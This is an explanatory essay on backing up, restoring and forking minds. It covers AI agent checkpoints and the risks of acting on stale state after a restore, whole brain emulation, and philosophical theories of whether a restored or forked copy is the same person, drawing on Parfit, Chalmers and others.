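# Backup and Restore of Minds: Identity, Security and the Effects of Imperfect Copying

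## What it means to back up and restore a mind

To back up a mind is to store a record of its state at one moment so that it can later be restored, or started again from that record. People who run AI agents (programs in which a language model works through a task largely by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a payment service) do both every day. Nobody has done either with a human being, unless a preserved brain counts as a backup, which is an open question. But much of the hard thinking about restored minds was first about humans, because novelists and philosophers took up the subject decades before AI agents existed.

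In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), a city's computer stores the minds of the dead and loads them into newly made bodies, as Sandberg and Bostrom recount in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). Twenty years after Clarke's novel, Varley (1976), in *The Phantom of Kansas*, turned the idea into a bank service with regular recording appointments and a vault. A large group of science fiction authors has since found the comparison with software backup "irresistible", according to Matthews (2023) in *Transparent Minds in Science Fiction*. Sandberg and Bostrom trace the start of the technical literature to a 1989 report by Ralph Merkle on analysing the brain's wiring. Their roadmap lists "back-up copies" among the things that affordable brain emulation would make possible, if worries about identity could be met.

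### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from computing. A backup may be stored for years. A checkpoint is a backup of a running agent or program, which its operator takes so that work can resume from that point after a crash or a mistake. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 systems that checkpoint AI agents and found that they save different things. Some save the conversation, the agent's stored memory and its list of pending steps, but not the files it was working on. Others save the project files. Still others save the whole simulated computer in which the agent works, including running programs. Knowing that a checkpoint exists is therefore of little use without knowing what it contains.

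Rolling an agent back returns it to an earlier checkpoint and discards what it has done and learned since, but only inside the agent. In the model that Wu and colleagues propose, the parts that the checkpoint covers return to their saved states, the parts outside it stay as they are or restart from some other state, and the outside world stays in the present, so an email that the agent sent remains sent. Parts of the agent can also end up at different points in time. For example, Cline, a coding agent, lets its user restore the files while keeping the conversation, which can leave the agent with a record of edits that no longer exist.

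A fork is two or more copies running from the same backup, or a copy running beside the original. Forking is an ordinary training technique. For example, *SPROUT* (2026), a method for training agents to write software, saves the agent's files and the matching conversation after each turn, then starts several fresh copies from a chosen point, each of which tries its own continuation. Each copy writes to a separate layer on top of the shared history, so the copies inherit the same progress and cannot interfere with one another.

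A lossless backup or restore keeps every part of the original state; a lossy one leaves out or alters some of it. A copy of a file is lossless if every bit matches. By that standard, *SPROUT*'s checkpoints are lossy because they omit whatever was in the machine's working memory. The method restarts the tools and relies on the files and the conversation to supply everything the next step needs. That may be good engineering, but any claim about fidelity (how closely the restored copy matches the original) needs a stated measure.

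For a brain, it is harder to decide how accurate a copy must be. Sandberg and Bostrom think it very plausible that brains contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial differences grow over time. If so, even an excellent copy would soon diverge from its original. They suggest a less strict standard, under which a copy is good enough if its errors are smaller than the noise already present in the brain, so that anything the copy does is something the original might have done.

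Restoring a mind from a backup, even a lossless one, loses everything the mind gained after the backup was made. Fox, the heroine of Varley's story, wakes up two and a half years after her last recording. During that time, an earlier Fox composed a celebrated symphony of artificial weather. The money it earned is still in her bank account, but she can never recover the memory of composing it.

Philosophers distinguish qualitative identity from numerical identity. Two things are qualitatively identical if they are exactly alike, and numerically identical if they are one and the same thing. Two new copies of a book are qualitatively identical, but they are still two books, and damaging one leaves the other intact. Chalmers (2014) makes the same point in *Mind Uploading* with a twin who duplicates him molecule for molecule. The twin has all his qualities but is not him, because if someone kills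 Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers still dies. Here, "restored copy" means whatever runs after a restore, whether or not it is numerically identical with the original.

The last two terms come from cryptography. A cryptographic key is a secret number that lets its holder read protected data or sign messages. A signing key has a private half, which the holder keeps secret, and a public half, which anyone can use to check that a signature came from the private half. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and in practice changing a single bit of the data changes the fingerprint. A matching hash is therefore strong evidence that the data are the same as when the hash was first computed, but not that they are recent. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents recover from their own errors, starts each trial from a fresh restore and lets the model act only after a set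 of checks has passed, including hashes of the environment's state.

### Three kinds of mind and what a backup of each would hold

A preserved brain is the original organ, held in place by fixing chemicals or deep cold, rather than a record of it. To restore the person, someone would have to revive the tissue or read out its structure. A readout would have to capture at least the connectome, the complete map of the neurons and the synapses (the junctions where they signal to each other). How much else it would have to capture is still in dispute. Chalmers describes one possible procedure, in which technicians freeze the brain, analyse it layer by layer, and load the results into a computer model. The slicing destroys the organ, so the backup can be read only once. Sandberg and Bostrom judged the prospects for scanning a living brain without harming it to be poor, and Chalmers saw no such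 technology on the horizon either. Present neuroscience has no equivalent of Fox's regular appointments at the bank.

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulation from simulation. In their strict definition, the brain and the model each have a state and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and inputs. The model simulates the brain if the same inputs produce the same outputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if its rule is also the same as the brain's, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Backing up an emulation would be easier than creating one, since its state and program would both be files. Chalmers uses the term "delayed uploading" for scanning a brain now and activating the result later, which in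 the terms used here is a backup followed by a restore.

An AI agent has more pieces than either, and they live in different places:

- the weights, which are the numbers the neural network learned in training, and which anyone who holds the file can copy exactly;
- the context, meaning the text the model is working from at a given moment, with its instructions and the earlier conversation;
- stored memory, such as notes that the agent keeps from one session to the next;
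- tools, together with the files and running programs they act on;
- credentials, meaning the passwords and keys that let the agent into other people's systems.

An agent's own checkpoint often covers only some of these. The weights, for instance, commonly stay with the company that runs the model.

So far, only AI agents have been restored from backups. For them it is routine. Cline by default takes a checkpoint whenever it changes a file or runs a terminal command, and E2B, which rents out isolated computers for agents to work in, can start any number of new machines from one saved snapshot, with the programs still running. Researchers have simulated the nervous systems of a roundworm, a fruit fly and a mouse to various degrees, but a partial simulation of a species' wiring is far from restoring a particular animal with what it had learned. No person has been restored from a preserved brain,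 and no emulation of a human brain exists.

### Three questions about a restore

Asking whether a restore worked means asking at least three questions. Is the restored copy the same continuing agent as the original? Did the memories, values and secrets come through undamaged? Can other people safely rely on it? A restore can succeed on one of these and fail on another, as a case for each will show.

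Copying all of a mind's contents may not preserve identity. Chalmers imagines that someone scans Dave's brain without harming it and starts an upload from the scan. He calls the two resulting beings BioDave and DigiDave. Even if DigiDave remembers everything Dave remembered and cares about everything Dave cared about, BioDave is still living in Dave's body, and it seems natural to say that he keeps Dave's possessions and friends because he is Dave. Chalmers is unsure whether DigiDave would have been Dave if the scan had destroyed the brain, and theories that tie identity to the living organism, to psychological continuity or to the closest surviving successor give different answers. Varley's Fox has every memory up to the day of the recording, but she has no doubt that she is a new person, the fourth in a line.

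A restored mind can lose memories and still seem to be much the same person. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, the Substack writer eschwitz imagines a conscious AI neighbour called Shriya, who dies in a parachuting accident and is restored a week later from a five-month-old backup. She has to retake her knitting course. She doesn't remember promising in July to give lectures in China, and she dreads the idea. Yet she gets Shriya's possessions back, and nobody treats the accident as a death that lets others inherit. The case for calling her the same person weakens with older backups. A Shriya restored from a backup made at age five would be nothing like the woman who jumped, and eschwitz concludes that for such beings "same person" would have to become a matter of degree.

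A restored agent can be unsafe to trust even when its saved state is intact. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, describe an agent that is buying one laptop for a school. It saves a checkpoint before it asks for approval. The school then approves one purchase, and the agent authorises payment to one supplier. If the agent then restores the checkpoint to compare a second supplier, it may ask for the same approval again, or go ahead with the second supplier when payment to the first is already authorised. This risk is the same whether or not the restored agent counts as the same agent. Zheng and colleagues propose that the surrounding software keep approvals and payments in a record the agent cannot alter, and check every restore against it.

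Conversely, the people who run *SecondChance* can use a restored agent without first taking a view on personal identity. For their purpose, it is enough that the recorded values and the hashes match.

Chalmers treats whether an upload would be conscious at all as a separate question. It comes first for a human considering uploading, but the school with the laptop order can leave it open.

### An invented example: Monday's backup

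A fictional agent buys supplies for a small company, signs its orders with a private key so that suppliers can tell they are genuine, and deals regularly with a partner firm. On Monday its operator takes a complete and lossless backup. On Tuesday the agent makes a payment under a one-time approval, replaces its signing key, and learns that the partner is dishonest. On Wednesday a fault destroys the agent. On Thursday the operator restores it from Monday's backup, and every hash matches.

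| | In the restored copy | In the world on Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| The payment | Not yet made | Made, and the one-time approval spent |
| The signing key | The old key | Suppliers expect signatures from the new key |
| The partner firm | A normal business partner | Dishonest, as the agent found out on Tuesday |

The restored copy is identical to the agent as it was on Monday evening, but it could still pay the bill a second time, sign orders that suppliers should reject, and send money to a cheat.

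Small changes to the story raise different problems. If the agent had survived Wednesday and the operator had started the backup anyway, the result would be a fork, with two agents sharing one name but holding different signing keys and different opinions of the partner. If the backup had been slightly lossy, the restored copy might have kept a recognisable manner and most of its memories but had one digit of the old key wrong, and no one would accept anything it signed with that key.

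## Whether a restored copy is the same person

The purchasing agent restored from Monday's backup was a flawless copy that could cause trouble only because the outside world had changed. A person thinking of relying on a backup has a more basic worry about whether she would survive. To isolate that worry, assume that the restore is perfect. The backup was only a moment old, and the copy is conscious and has every memory, value and habit of the original. Is the person who wakes up the original, or someone new with her memories?

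Philosophers have mostly approached this question through the teletransporter, an imaginary machine that scans a traveller, destroys her body, and builds a molecule-for-molecule duplicate out of new matter elsewhere. Derek Parfit made the case famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A restore is much like a trip through a teletransporter with a pause in the middle, during which the traveller exists only as a record. If the copy runs on a computer, it also differs from the original in material, and only the brain's functional organisation carries over. Chalmers calls the view that the person survives optimistic and the view that she dies pessimistic. He leans towards optimism, but he would hesitate before letting anyone destroy his brain to upload it.

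### What the main accounts imply

Most philosophers think survival requires some kind of continuity between the earlier person and the later one, but they disagree about which kind. Almost nobody holds either of the most extreme positions. One is that a person needs exactly the same matter to survive, so replacing a single molecule in her brain ends her. The other is that the same kind of conscious states existing anywhere is enough, so killing someone who has an exact living twin takes nothing important from her.

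Psychological theories hold that a person survives only if their mind continues. Pruss (2006), a critic of such theories, gives an exact version for memory in *Identity and the Copying of Minds*. An earlier person is connected to a later one if the later one has a "quasi-memory" of something that happened to the earlier one. A quasi-memory is like a memory, except that it need not be of something that happened to oneself. Without that exception, the definition would assume the identity it is meant to explain. The two people are psychologically continuous if a chain of such connections joins them. The chain matters because a woman of eighty may remember being forty but nothing of being ten. Weir (2024) explains in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* that Parfit's favoured account of being the same person added the restriction that psychological continuity must not branch.

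If personal identity depends on psychological continuity, whether a restored copy is the same person depends on how the old mental states must cause the new ones. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, distinguishes a wide view from a narrow one. On the wide view, any causal route is enough, including one through a scanner and a file, so a perfect restored copy is the original person. On the narrow view, the same mental hardware must carry the states throughout, so a copy on new hardware is someone else, however accurate it is. Weber thinks the narrow view has the best claim to be the standard one. Someone who holds the narrow view can believe that her survival depends on her mind and still expect not to survive a restore onto new hardware.

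Biological theorists think a person lasts as long as her brain or living body does. On their view, a copy made from a scan is never the original person, but reviving a preserved brain might bring the original person back. Chalmers finds it natural to compare such a revival to waking from a long coma.

Other philosophers, from Joseph Butler in the eighteenth century to Richard Swinburne in the twentieth, have thought that personal identity is a further fact beyond physical and psychological continuity, which might consist in having the same indivisible soul. Weir illustrates the appeal of this view with a patient whose surgeon is about to replace half her brain with silicon circuits. Someone with many of her traits will wake up, and it seems that either she or somebody else will experience waking, with no partial answer possible. But the view does not settle whether a restored copy is the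 same person. A backup records brain states, and, as Pruss notes about copying cases in general, someone who believes in souls would also need to know where the soul went.

Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory, proposed in 1981, holds that a person continues as whichever later being is most closely related to her, provided that it is close enough. A perfect copy is therefore the same person if the original is dead, but someone else if the original is still alive, because she is then her own closest continuer.

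According to theories of branching identity, more than one individual can continue the same person, so a perfect copy continues the original person whether or not the original, or another copy, is also alive. Michael Cerullo has defended such a theory, and so has Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*.

For copies started on new hardware from a perfect scan, the accounts have these consequences:

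| Account | One copy, original dead | One copy, original alive | Two copies, original dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity by any causal route, without branching | The copy is the original person | Strictly, neither is | Neither is |
| Psychological continuity in the same hardware | The copy is someone else | Only the living original is | Neither is |
| Biological continuity | The copy is someone else | Only the living original is | Neither is |
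| Further fact | No physical or psychological test can tell | At most one is | At most one is |
| Closest continuer | The copy is the original person | Only the living original is | A tie, with no clear winner |
| Branching identity | The copy continues the original person | Both do | Both do |

### One argument for each side

Chalmers gives one argument for pessimism and one for optimism, and thinks both are strong. The pessimistic argument again uses the case of BioDave and DigiDave, the man and the upload that exist after a harmless scan of Dave's brain.

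1. If the brain lives on after the scan, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the brain lives on, he is not Dave when the scan destroys it.
3. So DigiDave is not Dave when the scan destroys the brain.

The argument for the second premise is that DigiDave is the same in both stories, which differ only in what happened to a brain he has no further contact with.

An optimist has to answer this argument. A closest-continuer theorist rejects the second premise, because destroying the brain removes DigiDave's only rival. Someone could instead reject the first premise and insist that DigiDave is Dave even while BioDave is alive. But BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave, so BioDave and DigiDave would seem to be the same person, even though they now have different thoughts and surroundings. Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply is to treat the case as fission, where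 one person splits into two. Dave then survives as both men without being identical to either, so the optimist can grant that DigiDave is not identical to Dave but deny that this means Dave has died.

The optimistic argument starts with surgeons replacing 1% of Dave's brain each month with a silicon circuit that does the same job, until nothing biological is left after 100 months. Daveₙ is the man after n months.

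1. For every n below 100, Daveₙ₊₁ is the same person as Daveₙ.
2. If that holds at every step, Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.
3. So Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.

The second premise follows from repeatedly applying the rule that if a = b and b = c, then a = c. To reject the first, a pessimist has to say that replacing 1% of a brain can end a person. Chalmers then shrinks the steps to a single neuron or less. If swapping one neuron for a perfect substitute could kill someone, the ordinary death of neurons might be killing people without their noticing. The pessimist could instead say that survival comes in degrees and that Dave fades away over the 100 months, but then it is hard to explain why the normal turnover of matter in everyone's brain doesn't have the same effect.

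Chalmers also offers a version based on experience. Suppose Dave stays awake while his neurons are gradually replaced. Replacing a few neurons does not interrupt his consciousness from one moment to the next. If his consciousness is continuous from moment to moment, it is continuous over the whole procedure and forms a single stream. If there is a single stream, the person who had it at the start is still there at the end.

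The surgeons could work faster, taking hours instead of months, then minutes, then seconds. At the limit they replace the whole brain at once, which is instant uploading. Chalmers reasons that Dave survives gradual uploading, and that if he survives gradual uploading he survives instant uploading, so he survives instant uploading too. A pessimist can reply that Dave survives gradual uploading only because of its intermediate stages. People tend to judge that a ship remains the same ship if its owner replaces the planks one by one over the years, but that a duplicate built from scratch is a new ship. Chalmers considers this the pessimist's best reply, although he doubts that what is true of ships must be true of people. Whether a ship is the same ship may be partly a choice of words, but it is hard to believe that whether one has died is also partly a choice of words.

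### Whether slow replacement differs from scanning

*The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (Wiley and Koene, 2016) argues that it makes no sense to accept gradual replacement but refuse a scan, as many people would. In its first scenario, both procedures have the same end product, because a technician uses the scan data to build a brain of artificial neurons that matches, down to the last atom, the one gradual replacement would have produced. The paper then introduces an intermediate procedure, instantaneous replacement, in which artificial neurons enter the brain, learn how the natural ones behave, and all take over at once when someone flips a switch.

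Scanning and instantaneous replacement differ in distance. An artificial neuron sits a few thousandths of a millimetre from the natural one it replaces, whereas a scanned copy might be light years from the original brain. Wiley and Koene can find no distance at which survival would stop that isn't arbitrary. Instantaneous and gradual replacement differ in speed. Replacing a brain's neurons at a thousand a second would take around a thousand days, and they can find no speed at which survival would plausibly turn into death. If neither distance nor speed matters, a person would survive both gradual replacement and scanning, or neither. Wiley and Koene are optimistic about both, but someone certain that scanning kills could use the same argument to conclude that gradual replacement kills too.

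Weber answers that the speed of replacement matters for ordinary objects, so people would have to be a special case for it not to matter for them. A car remains the same car if mechanics replace its parts one at a time over the years, but not if they throw out every part overnight and assemble the same model from new ones. Weber explains the difference by immanent causation, in which an object's own earlier state brings about its later state. Once a new part has worked inside an object for a while, it becomes one of the old parts and helps bring about the object's later states.

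He illustrates this with an object made of 100 parts, in which a new part counts as old after three units of time. If someone replaces one part per unit, then after ten units three parts are new, and the other 97 are old parts causing the object's next state. At five replacements per unit, 85 parts are old, and at ten, 70 are. If someone replaces all 100 at once, none are old. Much depends on the assumption that parts become old in this way, which Weber finds plausible but does not derive from a more basic principle. He also accepts the awkward consequence that somewhere between slow and instantaneous replacement there must be either a sharp boundary between life and death or a range of cases with no definite answer.

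Weber's argument counts against restoring anyone from a stored record. Suppose one of Michelangelo's statues crumbled away, and someone then put every grain of the original matter back in its place. Weber thinks the result would be a replica, because the old statue's states did not cause the new one's in the right way. A person stored on a hard drive is in a similar position. If survival requires continuing mental hardware, she might survive gradual replacement of that hardware, but she would not survive being backed up, destroyed and restored on another machine.

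The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider raise a related objection about breaks in continuity. In Wiley's survey of rival theories, they belong with those who think that a person, like any physical object, must follow an unbroken path through space and time. They argue that even gradual uploading, however long it takes, must have a "dramatic moment" when the computer assembles the data and a new being starts. According to Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Chalmers replied that they had misunderstood the procedure, because the brain goes from 100% biological to 99% and so on, with no dramatic moment. That reply works if the replacement happens inside a working brain, but not for a backup, because every restore from a file has a moment when the copy starts running.

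### Why forks are the hard case

Someone can restore the same backup twice, producing two copies, A and B, of the original person, O. If O is the same person as A and also the same person as B, then A and B are the same person. But A and B are two different people, since A might be looking at the sea while B is looking at a wall, and if A died, B would still be alive. So at most one of them can be O. Since they start out exactly alike and came from the same file in the same way, neither has a better claim to be O.

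Parfit added the words "without branching" to his account, so a copy can be the original person only if there is no other copy. Weir points out that if a technician uploads a woman to one computer, the upload is her, but if the technician also uploads her to a second computer, neither upload is her. Oddly, whether the woman on the first computer is the original then depends on whether she was also uploaded to a second machine, which could be in another country. Backups make this worse, because the file remains available after the first restore. If a copy runs alone for a year and someone then starts a second one, it is hard to say who the first copy was during that year.

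Nozick accepts that identity can depend on rivals in this way. His theory works best when the rivals are unequal, as when the original is still alive. Suppose this time that Shriya, the imaginary AI neighbour in the parachuting accident, had a perfect backup, and her restored copy moves back into her house. A week later, rescuers find the original Shriya alive in a remote valley. A closest-continuer theorist now has to say that the copy is not Shriya, although nothing about the copy has changed. Chalmers reports that some philosophers find it unacceptable for a person's survival to depend on outside facts like this. When the rivals are equal, as with A and B, neither is the closest continuer.

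Parfit concluded, more radically, that identity does not matter. Suppose that being uploaded to one computer is as good as ordinary survival. Adding a second upload takes nothing away from the first, yet by the rule against branching it ends the original person. Parfit argued that this "double success" is not "a failure", because what a person has reason to care about is psychological connectedness and continuity, which he called relation R, and she has that relation to both copies. He also argued from borderline cases. If a future person has only some of someone's psychology, whether to call him the same person is partly a matter of choice, and what matters in survival should not depend on a choice of words.

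This makes forks much less frightening, but Weir stresses that Parfit did not transfer the whole value of survival to relation R. Parfit thought it reasonable to want somebody in the future to remember one's life and carry out one's plans, but he thought this concern should be weaker than the ordinary wish to go on living and should shrink as the connections weaken. Practical disputes also remain, and Chalmers asks whether BioDave and DigiDave have equal rights to what Dave owned if Dave survives equally as both.

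David Lewis tried to keep the common-sense view that one's own survival matters. He took a person to be a series of stages spread out over time, much as a road is a series of stretches. Two roads can share a stretch before they part. Lewis held that a fork likewise involves two people who shared all their stages until the copying, and that both survive it. Surprisingly, this means the number of people in a room today depends on how many copies someone makes tomorrow. Parfit found a more serious difficulty, which Weir retells with computers. Suppose a mind is uploaded to two computers, and someone destroys the second soon afterwards. The person who ended up in the second computer has died. Before the upload, he could have known that someone psychologically continuous with him would live on in the first computer, but that person would not be him. So caring about continuity and caring about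 one's own survival still differ, as Lewis conceded.

Wiley thinks the discussion starts from a prejudice in favour of the original body. People say that if a scan left them unharmed, they would stay where they were and "just a copy" would wake up in the machine. Wiley calls this circular because it assumes from the start that "they" and "them" refer only to the person in the old body. The person in the machine would be just as sure that she had moved. He compares a fork to a cell dividing, which leaves two cells of equal standing and no original. He also does not think the feeling of staying in place is good evidence. Parents carry sleeping children from one room to another, and people in virtual-reality experiments can come to feel that they have a different body, yet nobody thinks these experiences threaten their identity.

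Cerullo requires the later person to have at least half of the earlier one's psychological structure. He bases this threshold on the results of brain surgery. People can survive the loss of one hemisphere, and he thinks one stream of consciousness becomes two in patients who have had most of the connections between their hemispheres cut. Philosophers disagree about what happens to personal identity in those patients, which weakens his evidence.

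Branching identity still faces a logical problem. Weir points out that if A and B differ, they cannot both be numerically identical to one particular thing. A defender of branching has to deny that identical things share all their properties, or else say that a person is not a particular thing. Wiley takes the second option and treats a person as a type, or pattern, that can exist in more than one body. But he also says that the pattern splits into two as soon as the copies begin to have different experiences. If so, each copy descends from the original without being strictly identical to her, and his view may be closer to Parfit's than the name "branching identity" suggests.

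### If only information can be sent

Goldwater argues that uploading could work only if minds were patterns. As a child, he was mystified that his father's fax machine could send a sheet of paper down a telephone line while the sheet stayed in the machine. The machine actually sends information, and another machine uses it to print a duplicate. Goldwater thinks uploading is the same kind of process, so it could send a person only if she were the information itself rather than a brain or a body.

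He illustrates the choice with a novelist and a painter. The novelist can be content if every existing copy of her book burns, provided that somebody prints it again, because a novel is an abstract object that can exist in many places at once. A painting is a single concrete thing, so the painter would not accept a copy in its place. If people are like novels, forks are harmless, and a person could have as many instances as a book has copies. If they are like paintings, every restored copy is a reproduction of the original person.

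Most theorists of identity treat people as concrete things, even psychological theorists, who might seem likely to accept that a person can survive uploading. Goldwater thinks that talk of "transferring" memories has misled them, because a brain transplant moves memories as the post office moves a letter, whereas a scanner duplicates them as a fax machine does. He makes the same complaint about gradual uploading, which he regards as repair rather than uploading, since replacing a sheet of paper bit by bit doesn't send anyone a fax.

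Weber dismisses this last point as a dispute about a word, and for gradual replacement he seems right. But the point exposes a gap in the optimistic argument. Speeding up the surgery only puts a new brain in Dave's own skull. To extend the argument to a copy in another place, an optimist also needs something like Wiley and Koene's argument that distance is irrelevant, which they say earlier versions left out.

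Goldwater claims only that uploaders need people to be abstract objects, not that people are. He also defends the idea against some quick objections, including Parfit's view that nobody could love a type (a kind of thing rather than a particular instance) as they love a person. People do love particular books and symphonies, and not merely particular copies or performances. Walker, in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, would settle for less than full identity. He thinks uploading loses the token (the particular instance) but saves the type, and that the loss may be worth accepting.

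Pruss raises a puzzle about what a backup file could preserve. Two people happen to have identical brains. A technician scans both brains, destroys them, and saves the scans on one hard drive. The drive's compression software detects that the two files are identical, so it keeps one and adds a note that there was another just like it. Could anyone restore both people from that drive, and if so, which restored copy would be which person?

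Pruss backs this up with an argument against psychological theories. In his example, a machine reads the brains of two people, Ann and Beth (the names are added here), one bit at a time, and writes a third brain. When the two bits agree, it writes that bit. When they differ, it checks a switch and writes the bit of whichever person it is set to. On a psychological theory, Ann survives in the third brain if the switch is set to Ann, and Beth survives if it is set to Beth. If Ann and Beth are exactly alike, the bits always agree and the machine never checks the switch. Yet the theorist still seems committed to saying that the switch determines who survives, which Pruss finds absurd. One possible answer is that both women fuse into one. Pruss replies that if the switch is set to Ann, the third brain is still a copy of Ann's, because changing Beth's brain would have made no difference to it.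 He presents the paper as a draft whose arguments do not entirely convince him. The arguments also do not affect the narrow view, on which no one survives the copying. Two copies started from one backup match as exactly as Ann and Beth until they begin to diverge, although two human brains never will.

### Whether such survival is worth wanting

Transhumanists hope that technology will let people overcome their biological limits, and some look forward to backups as a way to escape most causes of death. Weir argues that their position depends on two incompatible views of identity. They want to be uploaded because they want to go on living. If Parfit is right, that wish makes full sense only if identity is something deep, such as having the same soul. But they believe uploading would work because they think a person is just a pattern of information or psychology, and according to Parfit, one's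 own survival does not matter if that view is true.

Ernest Sosa rejects Parfit's claim that survival would stop mattering if it were only a pattern. He imagines a man who loves cubes but has never cared about square faces. When the man learns that a cube just is a solid with six square faces, he should start to value such solids rather than stop loving cubes. By the same reasoning, a person who learns that her survival consists in psychological continuity without branching should start to value that. Weir replies that a woman who treasures amethyst because she believes it magically prevents drunkenness can reasonably change her mind about its worth when she learns that it is only violet quartz.

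Weir's example shows that such a change of mind is reasonable, but not that everyone has to make it. If a person mostly wants her projects finished and her children looked after by someone who remembers them, a restored copy may give her what she wants. Sosa has more trouble with forks, because he has to say that a second upload is as bad as death. Mark Johnston avoids this by allowing people to extend their self-concern to both copies in such bizarre cases, while holding that identity matters in ordinary life. Weir answers that for a transhumanist the bizarre cases are the ones that matter. He adds that if only memories and plans would continue, he would rather live on by having children and writing philosophy articles.

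### What philosophers and the public believe

Surveys of philosophers show no consensus, and they show more pessimism about uploading than about teletransportation. Chalmers reports the results of a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers. On the teletransporter, 38% accepted or leaned towards survival and 31% towards death. Their answers followed their theories, though not perfectly:

| View of personal identity (2009) | Teletransporter: survival | Teletransporter: death |
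|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 67% | 22% |
| Biological | 12% | 70% |
| Further fact | 33% | 47% |

In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers a larger set of questions than in the earlier survey. On the teletransporter, 35% chose survival and 40% chose death. This is not good evidence that opinion had shifted since the earlier survey, because the 2020 survey covered a wider range of philosophers and its percentages leave out those who skipped the question or did not know the subject. Bourget and Chalmers also asked about mind uploading, described as replacing the brain with a digital emulation. Of the about 1,000 people who answered, 27.5% accepted or leaned towards survival, 54% accepted or leaned towards death, and 18% gave some other answer.

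It seems surprising that 54% called uploading death, since the psychological view was the most popular account of identity in the same survey, with 44% against 19% for the biological view and 15% for a further fact. The narrow view, on which a mind has to stay in the same hardware, would explain some of this result. Doubts about machine consciousness probably explain some of it too, as only 39% of those who answered a separate question thought that some future AI systems would be conscious. A philosopher who thinks an emulation would feel nothing will call uploading death whatever her theory of identity, so the 54% doesn't reliably show what philosophers think about a restore that is assumed to be perfect and conscious.

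Much less is known about what other people think. Psychologists have found that people who are more afraid of death are more likely to morally approve of hypothetical mind uploading. But someone could approve of uploading and still doubt that the upload would be the same person. Chalmers expects that if gradual uploading became common, most people would soon accept it as survival, because their friends and relatives would say afterwards that nothing had changed. But a perfect copy would say that whether or not the original person had survived.

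## How much a person can lose and still be restored

Arguments about identity usually assume a perfect copy made a moment ago, but a backup used in practice would be older and might be partly damaged. Age and damage cause different kinds of loss. An old backup returns a person to a state she was once in, whereas a damaged one may produce a mixture of memories and habits that nobody ever had.

### Time lost since the last backup

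Shriya, eschwitz's imaginary AI neighbour, pays for an expensive backup once a year. She dies in August, and the copy restored from her March backup feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke up in August. He compares this to the video-game character Mario, who "dies" by going back to a save point. He leaves open whether the missing five months are a lost part of a life, which her friends should mourn, or just something she has forgotten.

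Anyone with yearly backups should expect a loss of about this size. Let T be the time between backups. If a fatal failure is equally likely at any moment, the time since the last backup is equally likely to be anything from zero to T, so the average loss is T/2. For Shriya that is six months, and the worst case is twelve. Monthly backups would cut the average to about two weeks, at twelve times the price. If each backup has an independent chance q of being unreadable, the average loss rises to T/2 + Tq/(1 − q), because the person sometimes has to fall back on an earlier one. With one bad backup in ten, someone with yearly backups loses a little over seven months on average. Real accidents are more likely at some times than others, though, and Shriya could have reduced her loss by making a backup on the morning of her jump.

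The Shriya who lived from March to August is much like a traveller in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The traveller has used a teletransporter many times. One day a new scanner records him without destroying his body, but it damages his heart. He will die within days, while his replica on Mars can expect to live another forty years. Parfit calls this the Branch-Line Case. Over a video link, the replica promises to look after the traveller's family and finish his book, which the dying man finds only slightly consoling. Parfit grants that it is natural to think the dying man's prospects are almost as bad as ordinary death, but argues that they are about as good as ordinary survival.

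Ordinary amnesia offers some support for this claim. In *Personal identity and division*, Speaks (2018) compares the traveller's case to Parfit's experience with a sleeping pill that wipes out the memory of the last half hour before sleep. If Parfit solves a problem during that half hour, he has to write himself a letter, and he once found such a letter under his razor. Few people would be terrified of taking the pill. Speaks suggests that the traveller's loss is similar, since his replica will lack only his last few thoughts and experiences.

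But the pill leaves the sleeper's brain alive all night, and anyone who thinks survival depends on the brain will say this is why the pill is harmless. Speaks considers another difference, that the traveller and his replica are alive at the same time, and doubts that it matters much. Shriya and her restored copy are never alive at the same time, so in that respect she is closer to the sleeper than the traveller is.

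The comparison with amnesia gets weaker as the backup gets older. In one of eschwitz's variations, Shriya hasn't been able to afford a backup for ten years, so at thirty-five she is restored as she was at twenty-five. Parfit points out that most people with amnesia lose the memories of their experiences and some facts about their lives, but still know how to speak or swim. Someone who lost ten years to amnesia might keep many of the skills she learned in that time, and perhaps much of the character she developed. A backup made before those ten years contains neither, and one made in childhood would contain almost nothing of the adult her friends knew.

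### Property, promises, prizes and punishment

The restored copy, whom eschwitz calls Shriya-2, has to live among people who dealt with the original after March. Property is the easiest to settle. She takes over Shriya's possessions, and it would be odd if she did not also take over a loan Shriya took out in June. The law could arrange this without deciding whether she is the same person, much as it passes an estate to an heir.

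It is less clear whether a restored person must keep the original's promises. eschwitz thinks that Shriya-2 should perhaps give the lectures in China that the original promised in July. If the backup were five years old, maybe she would not have to, and if it were from childhood, presumably not. The organisers relied on the promise equally in all three cases, but the older the backup, the less the person who would have to keep the promise resembles the person who made it. Parfit's letter under the razor suggests a partial remedy, which is for Shriya to keep a record of what she has promised and why. Her successor would then at least know about the lectures, even if she still dreaded them.

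The original might also have won a Nobel prize for work done after the backup. Shriya-2 could spend the prize money, as Varley's Fox could spend the earnings from a symphony she did not remember composing. It is less clear whether Shriya-2 deserves the honour, and she might be unable to explain the work to an audience. She would also have trouble claiming the original's achievements while disowning any crimes from the same months.

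Suppose the original did commit a crime in July. eschwitz gives Shriya-2 a defence beyond not remembering it. If a technician had started the March backup in a second body straight away, that copy would have lived her own life through the summer, and nobody would hold her responsible for what the other Shriya did in July. Shriya-2 comes from the same backup. The only difference is that the technician waited five months before starting her, and it is hard to see how waiting could make her guilty.

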